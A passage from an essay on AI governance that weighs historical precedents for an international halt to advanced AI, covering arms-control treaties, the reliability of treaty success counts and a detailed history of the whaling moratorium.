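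### What restraint has depended on

According to Maas, it seems to have been easier for a country to hold back on its own when a technology took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way. It also helped if a single institution was in charge and the public disliked the idea. The nuclear bomber fits well, because it had no commercial market and one president could end it. AI companies sell each new model while they build the next, and several of them are in the race. Maas made this comparison in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and the commercial difference has grown a lot since. He also thinks that AI lacks many of the features that have made joint bans possible. He concludes that we should be less pessimistic than most people are, without being very optimistic.

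The conditions are clearer when we compare technologies directly. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked at four that people already propose as models for AI. Some of the features he compared were these:

| | Serious risks | Dual-use | Hard to enter the field | Physical things to control |
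|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear technology** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **The internet** | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| **Encryption** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Genetic engineering in the 1970s** | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Nuclear technology has a yes in every column, and states have contained it better than Kennedy feared when he forecast 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders can't read them, was harder to contain. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but people who badly wanted it got it anyway. American companies lost sales to foreign ones, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding decades later. A 1996 report criticized the controls, and most were gone within a few years. Vermeer concludes that governments should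 be wary of any plan that depends on controlling software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

The history of genetic engineering includes both a successful pause and a failed one. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and worried that altered microbes might cause cancer. Leading scientists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975 about 140 people, among them five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under restrictions. Forty years later, scientists called for a halt to editing the genes of human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done it. Other researchers had known and not stopped him. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Afterward, scientists could not agree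 whether a moratorium was a good idea.

Vermeer thinks the first group could reach agreement because it was small and faced a narrow question about laboratory safety. The later debate involved more people, more money and a moral disagreement that no experiment could settle. He infers that a halt to AI would fail unless people first agreed on the danger, and points out that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause had no effect, even on many of those who signed it. An accident that frightened the public might change this. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress on governance may become politically possible only in a crisis.

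Vermeer thinks the right model for governing AI depends on how the technology develops. If dangerous AI needs huge resources and equipment that inspectors can find, the nuclear model may suit it. If the dangers are small, light regulation like the internet's may be enough. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, controls may fail as they did with encryption, and governments would have to rely on shared norms, as biologists did. Miotti expects AI to move in this direction, and thinks better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If both are right, the nuclear comparison is sound for now but will eventually stop applying.

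### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts most of the differences that critics point out, such as the speed of AI progress and the leading role of private companies. But she found that researchers mostly use the comparison in ways that don't depend on the two technologies being alike.

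One use of this history is as a source of ideas. Hendrycks and two colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power deters the others from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. This may answer Ash, since a state doesn't need its own superintelligence to wreck a rival's data centre, provided it learns of the project in time.

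We can also learn from past failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international body in control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the studies Hatz reviewed attributes this to suspicion that the plan would preserve America's lead. Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China terms once America is sure to win invites the same suspicion, though he expects China to have little choice but to accept by then.

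Hatz also thinks the plan's history makes people more willing to take equally bold ideas about AI seriously. For a few years after the war, officials discussed handing the most powerful weapon in the world to an international authority, which would have sounded absurd in 1938.

Hatz defends the analogy in a way that concedes a good deal to the sceptics. If nuclear history mainly supplies concepts, warnings and boldness, we can't use it to estimate how likely an AI treaty is to succeed. Her sample is probably also biased in favour of the analogy, because she included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations, and someone who thought the comparison worthless would be unlikely to write one. She also notes that AI changes so quickly that the most relevant period of nuclear history may change before researchers can publish.

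In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) warned in September that nuclear analogies are steering American policy off course. These analogies have encouraged racing as well as treaties. The congressional commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project used one, as did the energy secretary, Chris Wright, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons does find one comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may later help criminals or terrorists. Gibbons sees this concentration of power as a danger, while Grace sees it as a reason to be hopeful about a pause. Both can be right, because when only a few people make the decisions, they can stop quickly and can also do great harm.

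The Manhattan Project is a strange model for a race. Its founders feared a German bomb, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided in June 1942 against a rush to build one. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The United States was racing a rival that had dropped out. No agreement was involved, so this isn't a precedent for a treaty, but it does show how much a country can spend on a race when it doesn't know what its rival is doing.

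### Where the three views part

Fatalists, confident readers of history and cautious ones disagree on seven questions:

1. Are the successes typical? Maas thinks we have forgotten many cases of restraint. A fatalist can reply that no list of successes gives a success rate until somebody counts the failures as well.
2. Did the agreement cause the restraint? If states mostly sign away what they no longer want, even a long list of treaties proves little.
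3. Does each side gain from holding back? Barnett's shared danger and Aschenbrenner's decisive prize give opposite answers, and both are forecasts.
4. Can anyone detect cheating? Miotti's hopes rest on chips and data centres, while sceptics worry about algorithms that leave no trace.
5. How many have to agree? Grace counts about five people. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, the number could run to thousands.
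6. Do states act before a disaster? In TIME, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them not to wait for "another warning shot". Vermeer and Chatham House suspect that they will.
7. Does restraint last long enough? The selection argument predicts that it will eventually break down, but a pause may need to last only a few years.

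## Are the successes typical?

The ozone treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban on biological weapons and the whaling moratorium are famous partly because people remember them as successes. Anyone looking for rivals who held back would find them quickly whether governments succeed in half of their attempts or in one out of a hundred. A single success can refute the claim that no race can be halted, but to estimate how likely the next attempt is to work, we also have to count the failures.

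Papers on AI treaties make both weaker and stronger claims about past agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that discusses precedents for each of its articles, treats earlier agreements as evidence that similar mechanisms are feasible, but not as a guarantee that they would work for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) assumes that arms control has been a successful way to reduce catastrophic risk, and concedes that this "may be incorrect".

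### What studies of treaties found

In a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues tried to measure how well treaties work in general. Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but nobody had brought together the research on their effects. As Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

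The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the team converted the results to a common scale and compared treaties in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction. Some others may have done harm. For example, studies found more child labour after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments had signed for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring the treaty.

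The team also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body, was associated with better results. In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that treaties in these other fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Treaties negotiated by a few countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories.

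This counts against treating the famous treaties as typical, because they belong to fields where the team found no measurable effect overall. But failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman say that many of these treaties have either not worked or "been insufficiently studied". An average can also hide a few large successes among many treaties that did nothing.

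The review is an even less direct guide to an AI pause. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the two-country agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union and would leave out a similar one between the United States and China. Under many of the treaties it covered, governments promise to treat their own people better, and breaking such a promise gives a government no advantage over its rivals. The result on small groups is encouraging for a pact between two powers, but the one on enforcement is less so, because a fine or an expulsion would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it supreme.

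### How rarely rivals limit their arms

Arms control is a closer parallel to the AI race, since it asks adversaries to give up something that each could use against the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call it "exceedingly rare historically." They find this puzzling because two rivals who both build more weapons often end up with about the same balance of power as before, when they could have agreed to keep that balance and saved the money.

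The two political scientists studied Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure is not a failure rate. In each setting, rivals failed to reach deals that could have left both sides better off, mainly because inspections good enough to catch cheating would also have exposed military secrets. Some deals in the same settings succeeded, including limits on battleships in the 1920s and the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

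*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly two every three years, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The count is generous in including terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between fairly friendly states, but it leaves out unwritten understandings.

Neither work shows how often a serious attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 200 dangerous rivalries, that governments negotiated seriously in 20 of them, and that 6 of the resulting agreements held. Arms control then succeeded in 3 per cent of rivalries but in 30 per cent of serious attempts. Both figures would be accurate, but the first supports a much more pessimistic view of coordination.

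For AI, the lower figure fits a forecast made before anyone knows whether the United States and China will try to reach an agreement. The higher figure fits better once they are negotiating seriously. It would probably overstate the chances of a campaign to bring reluctant governments into negotiations, since governments tend to negotiate when a deal already looks possible.

The rate may also change over time. Most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century, and Coe and Vaynman suspect this is because satellites and electronic eavesdropping let states watch one another without inspectors. If so, we can learn little from the eighteenth century about the chances now.

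### Failures and successes that nobody counts

Researchers have mostly studied international agreements that exist. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, complained that their field had "no control groups". Researchers had looked at successful treaties and concluded that whatever they had in common produces treaties. For instance, many credited networks of scientists with bringing about environmental agreements, but such networks were just as active on coral reefs, where governments agreed on no treaty. Failures like this are easy to overlook because a negotiation that never began leaves no text.

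Maas worries that people make the opposite mistake and forget the weapons nobody built. Some records may still be secret, and people may have dropped other proposals before writing them down.

These two biases needn't cancel out, because they affect different counts. Most cases on Maas's list involve one government dropping a project, often because it was expensive or disappointing. Finding more of them would show that restraint is common, but would be weak evidence that rivals can agree on it. Dimitrov and colleagues are writing about failures to agree, so the usual lists of precedents probably make rivals look better at reaching agreements than they were.

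Rivals sometimes hold back by tacit understanding, each refraining because it sees the other doing the same. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also count these understandings as arms control, though they regard them as rare. Such understandings leave even less evidence than failed negotiations do.

### How two disputed cases can decide the matter

Even a complete list would leave arguments about what to call a success. Suppose a historian finds ten attempts by rivals to limit a dangerous competition. A pessimist thinks that each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, and an optimist thinks it was 30 per cent. If the historian counts two successes, we can work out how probable that result would be on each view. There are 45 ways to pick which two of the ten succeeded, so:

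- on the optimist's view, the probability is 45 × 0.30² × 0.70⁸, or about 0.233
- on the pessimist's view, it is 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸, or about 0.075

The result is about three times as probable if the optimist is right, so it favours the optimist by about 3 to 1. If the historian counts four successes, there are 210 ways to pick them:

- on the optimist's view, the probability is 210 × 0.30⁴ × 0.70⁶, or about 0.200
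- on the pessimist's view, it is 210 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶, or about 0.000965

Now the evidence favours the optimist by about 207 to 1. The same method gives the odds for other counts:

| Successes in ten attempts | Which rate the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 per cent, by 21 to 1 |
| 1 | 5 per cent, by 2.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 30 per cent, by 3.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 30 per cent, by 25 to 1 |
| 4 | 30 per cent, by 207 to 1 |

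Each success multiplies the odds in the optimist's favour by 6 (0.30 / 0.05), and each failure multiplies them by about 0.74 (0.70 / 0.95). Reclassifying one failure as a success therefore multiplies the odds by about 8, and reclassifying two multiplies them by about 66.

Two of the four famous cases could easily be counted as either successes or failures. The whaling moratorium ended most commercial whaling, but perhaps mainly because there were few whales left to hunt. Nearly every country has renounced biological weapons, but the Soviet Union was building a new programme to make them as it signed the ban. Suppose the historian has two clear successes, six clear failures and these two disputed cases. Someone who starts out favouring the pessimist's rate by 10 to 1 should still favour it by about 3 to 1 if they count both disputed cases as failures. If they count both as successes, they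 should favour the optimist's rate by about 21 to 1. Two people with the same starting odds can therefore agree on all the facts of these cases and still disagree about which rate is more likely.

A yes-or-no verdict is often too crude. Scharre and Lamberth place success on a spectrum, since few agreements have no violations and some work for a time and then collapse. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) makes a similar point about international organisations, which can survive while doing little. If the historian gave each disputed case half a point, the odds would be about 25 to 1 for the optimist.

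Most attempts fail whether the success rate is 5 or 30 per cent, but the difference affects which attempts are worthwhile. At 30 per cent, the gain from success needs to be only a little over twice the loss from failure, compared with nineteen times at 5 per cent.

Missing cases also affect the odds. If the historian had overlooked ten failures, four successes in twenty attempts would favour the optimist by only about 10 to 1, and two in twenty would favour the pessimist by nearly 7 to 1. Because the pessimist expects so few successes, one overlooked success outweighs five overlooked failures at these two rates.

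The arithmetic also treats the ten attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, and neither is quite true. The treaties on nuclear and biological weapons came out of the same few years of Cold War diplomacy, so they may amount to less than two separate pieces of evidence. Vaynman also argues that the chances vary with politics. A government that is sure its rival would cheat signs nothing, but if upheaval in the rival's politics makes it less sure, a deal with strict inspections may become worth the risk. The 1987 missile treaty came when Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet politics and the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Ronald Reagan. If she is right, a long stretch of failure between two hostile powers may be weak evidence about their chances of a deal when politics changes in one of them.

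### Which cases resemble AI

To estimate a chance from history, we have to decide which past cases to count. Statisticians call that group the reference class, and different classes give different answers about AI:

| Reference class | What the record suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties among many countries | Measurable effects only in trade and finance | Most don't ask rivals to give up an advantage |
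| Arms control agreements | Rare, but more common since the 1950s | The count includes terms imposed on losers |
| Technologies that governments gave up | Restraint is fairly common | Many were of little use, and few involved an agreement |
| Rivals halting a profitable dual-use technology before it did visible harm | Almost no cases | Too few attempts to give a rate |

The last class sounds most like AI, and sceptics tend to prefer it as a comparison. But if rivals have hardly ever attempted such a halt, the lack of successes is weak evidence that one would fail. Ten attempts without a success would favour the pessimist by 21 to 1, but a record with no attempts would favour neither side. The closest case is the biologists' pause of the 1970s, which held, though it was short and the parties were scientists.

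*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares eight agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the ozone agreements. It includes both weapons and environmental treaties on the grounds that AI poses a risk of extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and that limiting it would mean lost income, as protecting the environment does. This is a sensible group for the paper's purpose, which is to study how treaties end. It can't show how often negotiators fail, because governments reached all eight agreements.

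The right past cases to compare also depend on what kind of agreement people want for AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. This plan should be compared with cases where two strong rivals accepted a limit for a few years. A permanent worldwide ban would have to be compared with much harder cases, and its odds would be worse based on the same history.

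### What a fair sample would look like

A fair sample would start from attempts and opportunities to reach agreement instead of from treaties. It is then hard to decide which missing treaties count as failures. Most countries have no treaty on street litter, and nobody considers that a failure of diplomacy. Dimitrov and colleagues suggest counting a missing agreement only if the countries could all have gained from one and something else also favoured it, such as a public campaign or the leading power's support. Their examples include missing treaties on small arms, short-range nuclear weapons and deforestation, on which talks had been failing since 1990.

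The historian would also have to define success before looking at how each case turned out, because someone who chooses the definition afterward can get nearly any answer. For a pause like Plan A, success might mean that the main rivals stayed within the limits for at least five years. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could pass that test for battleships, since it held for more than a decade before Japan abandoned it, but it would fail if success required permanent restraint.

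Scharre and Lamberth's survey goes some way towards a representative sample because it includes failures as well as successes, from medieval attempts to ban the crossbow to the modern ban on blinding lasers. They conclude that arms control between states is "the exception rather than the rule". But the survey covers only weapons, and mainly weapons that somebody tried to control.

A useful comparison is between poison gas and the bombing of cities in the Second World War, because it involves the same two rivals. When the war began, Britain and Germany both had gas and feared air raids on their cities. President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and both agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, but at first it showed much more restraint towards Britain, which could hit back. Then, on 24 August 1940, German bombers that had lost their way dropped their bombs on central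 London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and restraint collapsed. Even then, neither country used gas on the other's cities.

The rivals and their hatred of each other were the same, so something else must explain the difference. Scharre and Lamberth think it was mostly that the rule against gas was simpler. Everybody can tell whether an enemy has used gas. The rule on bombing allowed attacks on factories but not on the homes beside them, and crews could barely hit a city at the time, so an accident looked like a decision to escalate. Scharre argues in his earlier book *Army of None*, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that complete bans on a weapon have generally fared better than complicated rules about its use.

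Fear of retaliation mattered too. Japan used gas against China, which had none, so the same wartime taboo counts as a success in Europe and a failure in Asia. If Hunter Ash is right that nobody could strike back against a superintelligence, the Asian case may be the closer comparison for AI. The bombing case suggests a risk in Plan A. A pause at the level of top human experts would let companies keep running very capable systems while forbidding slightly better ones, and a mistake near that line could look like cheating.

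## Did the agreement cause the restraint? The whaling moratorium

Governments can fully comply with a treaty that doesn't require them to change their behavior. In the early 1990s, scholars including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes pointed out that states generally keep international agreements even though hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They concluded that clear rules, technical help and openness do more than sanctions to secure compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but thought this was because states mostly signed treaties that were easy to keep.

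They imagine a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost most of their rehearsals, and at fifteen in a district that still pays for rehearsals. The numbers are about the same, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

### How deep a treaty goes

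A treaty's depth of cooperation is the gap between what it allows and what the state would have done without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 whaling ships and would have kept them all. A treaty that allows 95 has a depth of 5, and one that allows 50 has a depth of 50, though the country might comply fully with either. Now suppose that whales have become so scarce that the owners would have scrapped 55 ships anyway. The treaty that allows 50 then has a depth of zero, but anyone who sees the fleet shrink from 100 ships to 45 may credit the treaty.

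Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need more enforcement, and use tariffs to show why. In their model, two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods and face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to cut it. If one country breaks a promise to cut, the other can punish it only by raising its own tariff again. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, two rounds of retaliation are enough to make cheating unprofitable. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

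Many treaties are shallow, meaning that they require little beyond what the parties would have done anyway. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both sides were already planning. The 1987 missile treaty went far deeper without any provision for punishment, but the Soviet Union was changing so fast that nobody can say what it would otherwise have done. In a set of environmental agreements, the deeper ones tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect).

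Enforcement can make a difference, as it did with oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but crews discharged many times the limit. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water and let ports detain any ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and nearly all owners complied.

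Whaling is a good test of the argument because governments agreed to limit it once while the industry was growing and again after it had shrunk.

### Limits during a boom

In December 1946, fifteen countries signed a convention in Washington that set up the International Whaling Commission. They wanted to conserve whales to allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". The Commission set a single shared limit for the Antarctic of 16,000 "blue whale units" a year. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or six of the smaller sei whales.

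All fleets shared one catch limit, and the season closed when they reached it. A company that held back left whales for its rivals, so the limit led companies to compete on speed. They bought more and faster ships, and the season shrank from about four months to about two. The whaling countries later divided the total into national shares, and Japanese companies bought British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets mainly to get the shares that came with them.

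The limits were also too high for the whales to sustain. The Soviet Union ignored even these, as Ivashchenko and Clapham worked out in *Too Much Is Never Enough* from once-secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers. Its fleets killed about 534,000 whales and reported only two thirds of them. In the Antarctic they declared 2,710 humpbacks and killed 48,721. This caused the population to crash and forced the shore whaling stations of Australia and New Zealand to close. The fleets were trying to meet production targets set in Moscow with little regard for how many whales were left. The industry probably never made a profit, so the Soviet Union gained little by cheating.

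The world catch peaked in 1964 at 91,783 whales, according to Inverse, an online science magazine, and Soviet ships took about 40 per cent of it. The full figures came to light only after the Cold War. NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015) reports that an adviser to the Russian government admitted the deception about the catch figures to an American biologist in 1993, and that Soviet scientists had secretly kept copies of the real records.

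This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would expect. Most of the limits required little, and when one required a real sacrifice, as with humpbacks, the Soviet Union broke it. Many people at the Commission knew the Soviets were cheating, though probably not how much, and nobody punished them. The cheating continued on a large scale until 1972, when international observers began to sail with the fleets.

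### The vote of 1982

The same year, a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, and the Commission refused. Over the next decade the industry shrank anyway. Reported catches of large whales fell from about 42,500 in 1970 to 29,200 in 1975. Companies turned to smaller species, above all the minke, which they had mostly ignored while there were bigger whales to hunt. Meanwhile the Commission protected one depleted species after another. It had banned hunting blue and humpback whales in the 1960s, and it added the fin whales of the Southern Hemisphere in 1976. In 1979 it banned factory ships, which process whales at sea, from hunting anything but minkes.

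In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7 to set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season, and promised to review the decision by 1990. Many of the votes came from countries with no whaling industry, some of which had joined only recently. But the 1946 convention lets a government opt out of a decision by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru objected, so the moratorium at first didn't bind the countries that did most of the whaling.

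The Commission's own list of catches, the IWC's *Total catches*, shows what they did next. If we leave out subsistence hunting, mostly by indigenous peoples, and count each Antarctic season in the year it began, the totals are:

| Year | Killed commercially | Killed under scientific permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 |
| 1987 | 1,182 | 373 |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 |
| 1990 | 0 | 332 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 |
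| 2018 | 606 | 640 |
| 2022 | 999 | 0 |

Commercial whaling therefore stopped within two years, even in countries that had the right to continue. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute the end of Soviet whaling in 1987 to both the moratorium and the cost of running the last fleet.

Japan stopped because of a threat from the United States. Under two American laws, the Pelly and Packwood–Magnuson amendments, the government could ban fish imports from a country that undermined a conservation agreement, and had to cut that country's fishing rights in American waters. Those rights were worth far more to Japan than whaling was. Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in return for keeping them. The United States could make this threat only because the Commission had voted for the moratorium, so the effects of the moratorium and of American pressure are hard to separate.

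The pressure ended within a few years, because American boats were by then catching all the fish in those waters and the United States had no access left to withhold. Japan had meanwhile begun whaling under a clause in the convention that lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research. It sent a research expedition to the Antarctic in the first season after its commercial hunt ended, and its scientific catch later grew to more than 1,200 whales a year. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the Antarctic permits were not for scientific research. Japan skipped one season, then resumed the hunt under a new research programme.

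Norway had never withdrawn its objection, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The United States formally found that Norway was undermining the moratorium but imposed no sanctions. Clay Hawes called the American effort misguided in *Norwegian Whaling and the Pelly Amendment*. Norway's catch rose from 157 minke whales in 1993 to 736 in 2014. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium that many countries consider illegal, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

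### Whaling in 2025 and 2026

Japan left the Commission in 2019 and began to hunt commercially in its own waters. It killed 270 whales in 2022, down from 640 in 2018, because it had stopped hunting in the Antarctic. It has since launched a new factory ship that cost about $47 million and added fin whales to its quota.

In Iceland, a single company, Hvalur, does nearly all the whaling. It stayed in port in 2025 and blamed low prices in Japan. *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company went out again in 2026 and had killed 80 fin whales by September, out of a quota of 150. The Icelandic government plans to introduce a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027.

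The Commission met in Hobart, Tasmania, that autumn. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a path back to commercial whaling (Mongabay, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day, and the moratorium, which the Commission had meant to review after a few years, remains in force after forty years.

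### The market or the ban

The most direct challenge to the moratorium's reputation comes from two economists, Schneider and Pearce (2005), who argue in *Did regulation save the whales?* that economic forces saved them. Their statistical analysis of twentieth-century catches considers shrinking stocks, cheaper substitutes for whale products, environmental feeling and rising incomes. They found that catches fell mainly because whales became so scarce that each one cost more to catch, and because people bought fewer whale products as they grew richer. Catches fell before the rules were introduced.

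Most of the decline in commercial whaling came before the moratorium took effect. Hunters killed 6,176 whales in 1986, about 7 per cent of the 1964 peak, and nearly all of them were minkes, which yield far less oil and meat than blue or fin whales. The Commission's earlier bans on hunting particular species probably deserve some credit for the decline, although it usually protected a species only after few were left to hunt.

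Whale stocks and incomes change too slowly to explain why, after 1986, Japan's Antarctic fleet went from killing 1,941 minkes in one season to killing none commercially in the next. The Antarctic minke hunt had not been in steady decline before the vote, either. The Commission raised its limit for minkes in the Southern Hemisphere from 5,690 for the 1977/78 season to 8,102 two years later. The moratorium and the American threats stopped an industry that had shrunk but was sustaining itself by hunting a new species.

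We can roughly estimate what the catch would have been without them. Japan was killing about 2,800 whales a year when it stopped. For Norway, *Economics and the Resumption of Commercial Whaling* models the minkes of the Northeast Atlantic and finds that the most profitable catch was between 1,600 and 1,750 a year if whaling paid well, and zero under other plausible prices and costs. Iceland might have added a few hundred. That makes between 3,000 and 5,000 whales in 1990, excluding the Soviet fleet, which would hardly have outlasted the Soviet Union. The actual catch in 1990 was 332, all of it under scientific permits. So the moratorium prevented the killing of perhaps 3,000 to 4,500 whales that year, which was around nine tenths of the remaining catch but less than a twentieth of the catch at whaling's peak.

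The moratorium now restrains whaling less than it once did. Norway, Iceland and Japan all hunt under their own limits, which the hunters often don't reach. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), counts more than 44,000 whales killed by the three countries since 1986, or a little over 1,100 a year. According to EIA's website, Norway's whalers fall far short of their quotas because fishing pays better, and the industry gave away more than 80 pallets of unsold whale meat in 2017. Russia inherited the Soviet objection and so is free to hunt whales, but it has no commercial whaling fleet. Ending the moratorium might therefore barely change the catch.

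Defenders of the moratorium can reply that it helped weaken the market. International rules against trade in whale products, which the three whaling countries reject, keep Norwegian and Icelandic meat out of nearly every market except Japan. Decades of campaigning have changed what people will eat and tolerate. According to EIA, at least 3,500 Japanese supermarkets have stopped selling whale and dolphin, and opposition to whaling in Iceland rose from 18 per cent in 2013 to 51 per cent in 2023. Companies also had little reason to replace old ships while the ban might last. Without the ban, an industry that had moved on from blue whales to fin whales, sei whales and then minkes might have found new customers and kept going. The sudden stop in 1987 makes this plausible for the first ten years or so. After that it is hard to judge, because EIA is a campaign group with its own reasons to describe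 whaling as a dying trade that survives on subsidies.

### What the recovery of whales shows

Some whales have recovered well. About 50,000 humpbacks were heading to Antarctic feeding grounds in September 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But humpback hunting was banned in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union stopped killing humpbacks in large numbers in the early 1970s. Their recovery is evidence that the earlier ban worked, and that observers helped by making it harder to ignore. It is weak evidence for the effect of the 1982 vote, which mainly protected minkes, which had never been close to extinction.

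A species recovers when people stop killing it, but a ban does not always stop the killing. Whaling countries had agreed to protect right whales before the Second World War, yet the Soviet Union killed 762 of them in the North Pacific and reported 11. In 2012 scientists estimated that about 30 were left in the eastern North Pacific.

As humpbacks recover, scarcity also adds less to the cost of whaling each year. If anyone wanted to hunt them on a large scale, preventing it would depend more on the moratorium than it did in 1986.

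### A halt to a declining industry and a halt to a growing one

The 1946 whaling convention is a closer parallel to AI than the moratorium, which people usually mean when they cite whaling as a precedent. Whaling countries made the convention while their industry was expanding and demand for its products was high, much as companies are expanding AI now. The limits they agreed on were too loose, companies raced to fill them, and one of the largest parties lied about its catch for decades. Governments agreed to a complete halt only when they had little whaling left to give up, ten years after refusing a temporary one.

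There is also reason to think that AI companies won't face the kind of decline in profits that whalers faced before the 1982 moratorium. Whalers made their own industry less profitable by depleting the whales. AI companies don't deplete anything comparable, and each improvement may make the next one more valuable. Their returns could still fall, for instance if progress stalls or investors lose patience. Governments might then find it much easier to agree on a halt, and the whaling case suggests that a halt would still be worthwhile, because it could keep the industry from reviving. But if dangerous AI arrives while returns are rising, a halt that depends on falling returns would come too late.

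The way Japan gave in is somewhat more encouraging. It stopped a hunt it wanted to continue because the United States could take away fishing rights it valued more. Advanced chips might provide similar leverage in an AI agreement, since few companies can make them and a government could withhold them from a country that broke the rules. The ozone treaty used trade in a similar way. But the threat to Japan lost its force once the United States had no fishing rights left to offer, and a threat to withhold chips would lose its force once China could make enough good ones itself.

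The tariff model suggests that the required penalty rises steeply with what each side gives up. Whaling was a minor industry in Japan, so a moderate penalty was enough. If Aschenbrenner is right about the value of a lead in superintelligence, no loss of trade could outweigh it. Downs and colleagues concede, however, that changes in prices, technology and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. Icelanders turned against whaling within a decade. If leaders changed their minds about superintelligence in the same way, a treaty could set strict limits with only modest penalties.

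### Evidence that would settle the question

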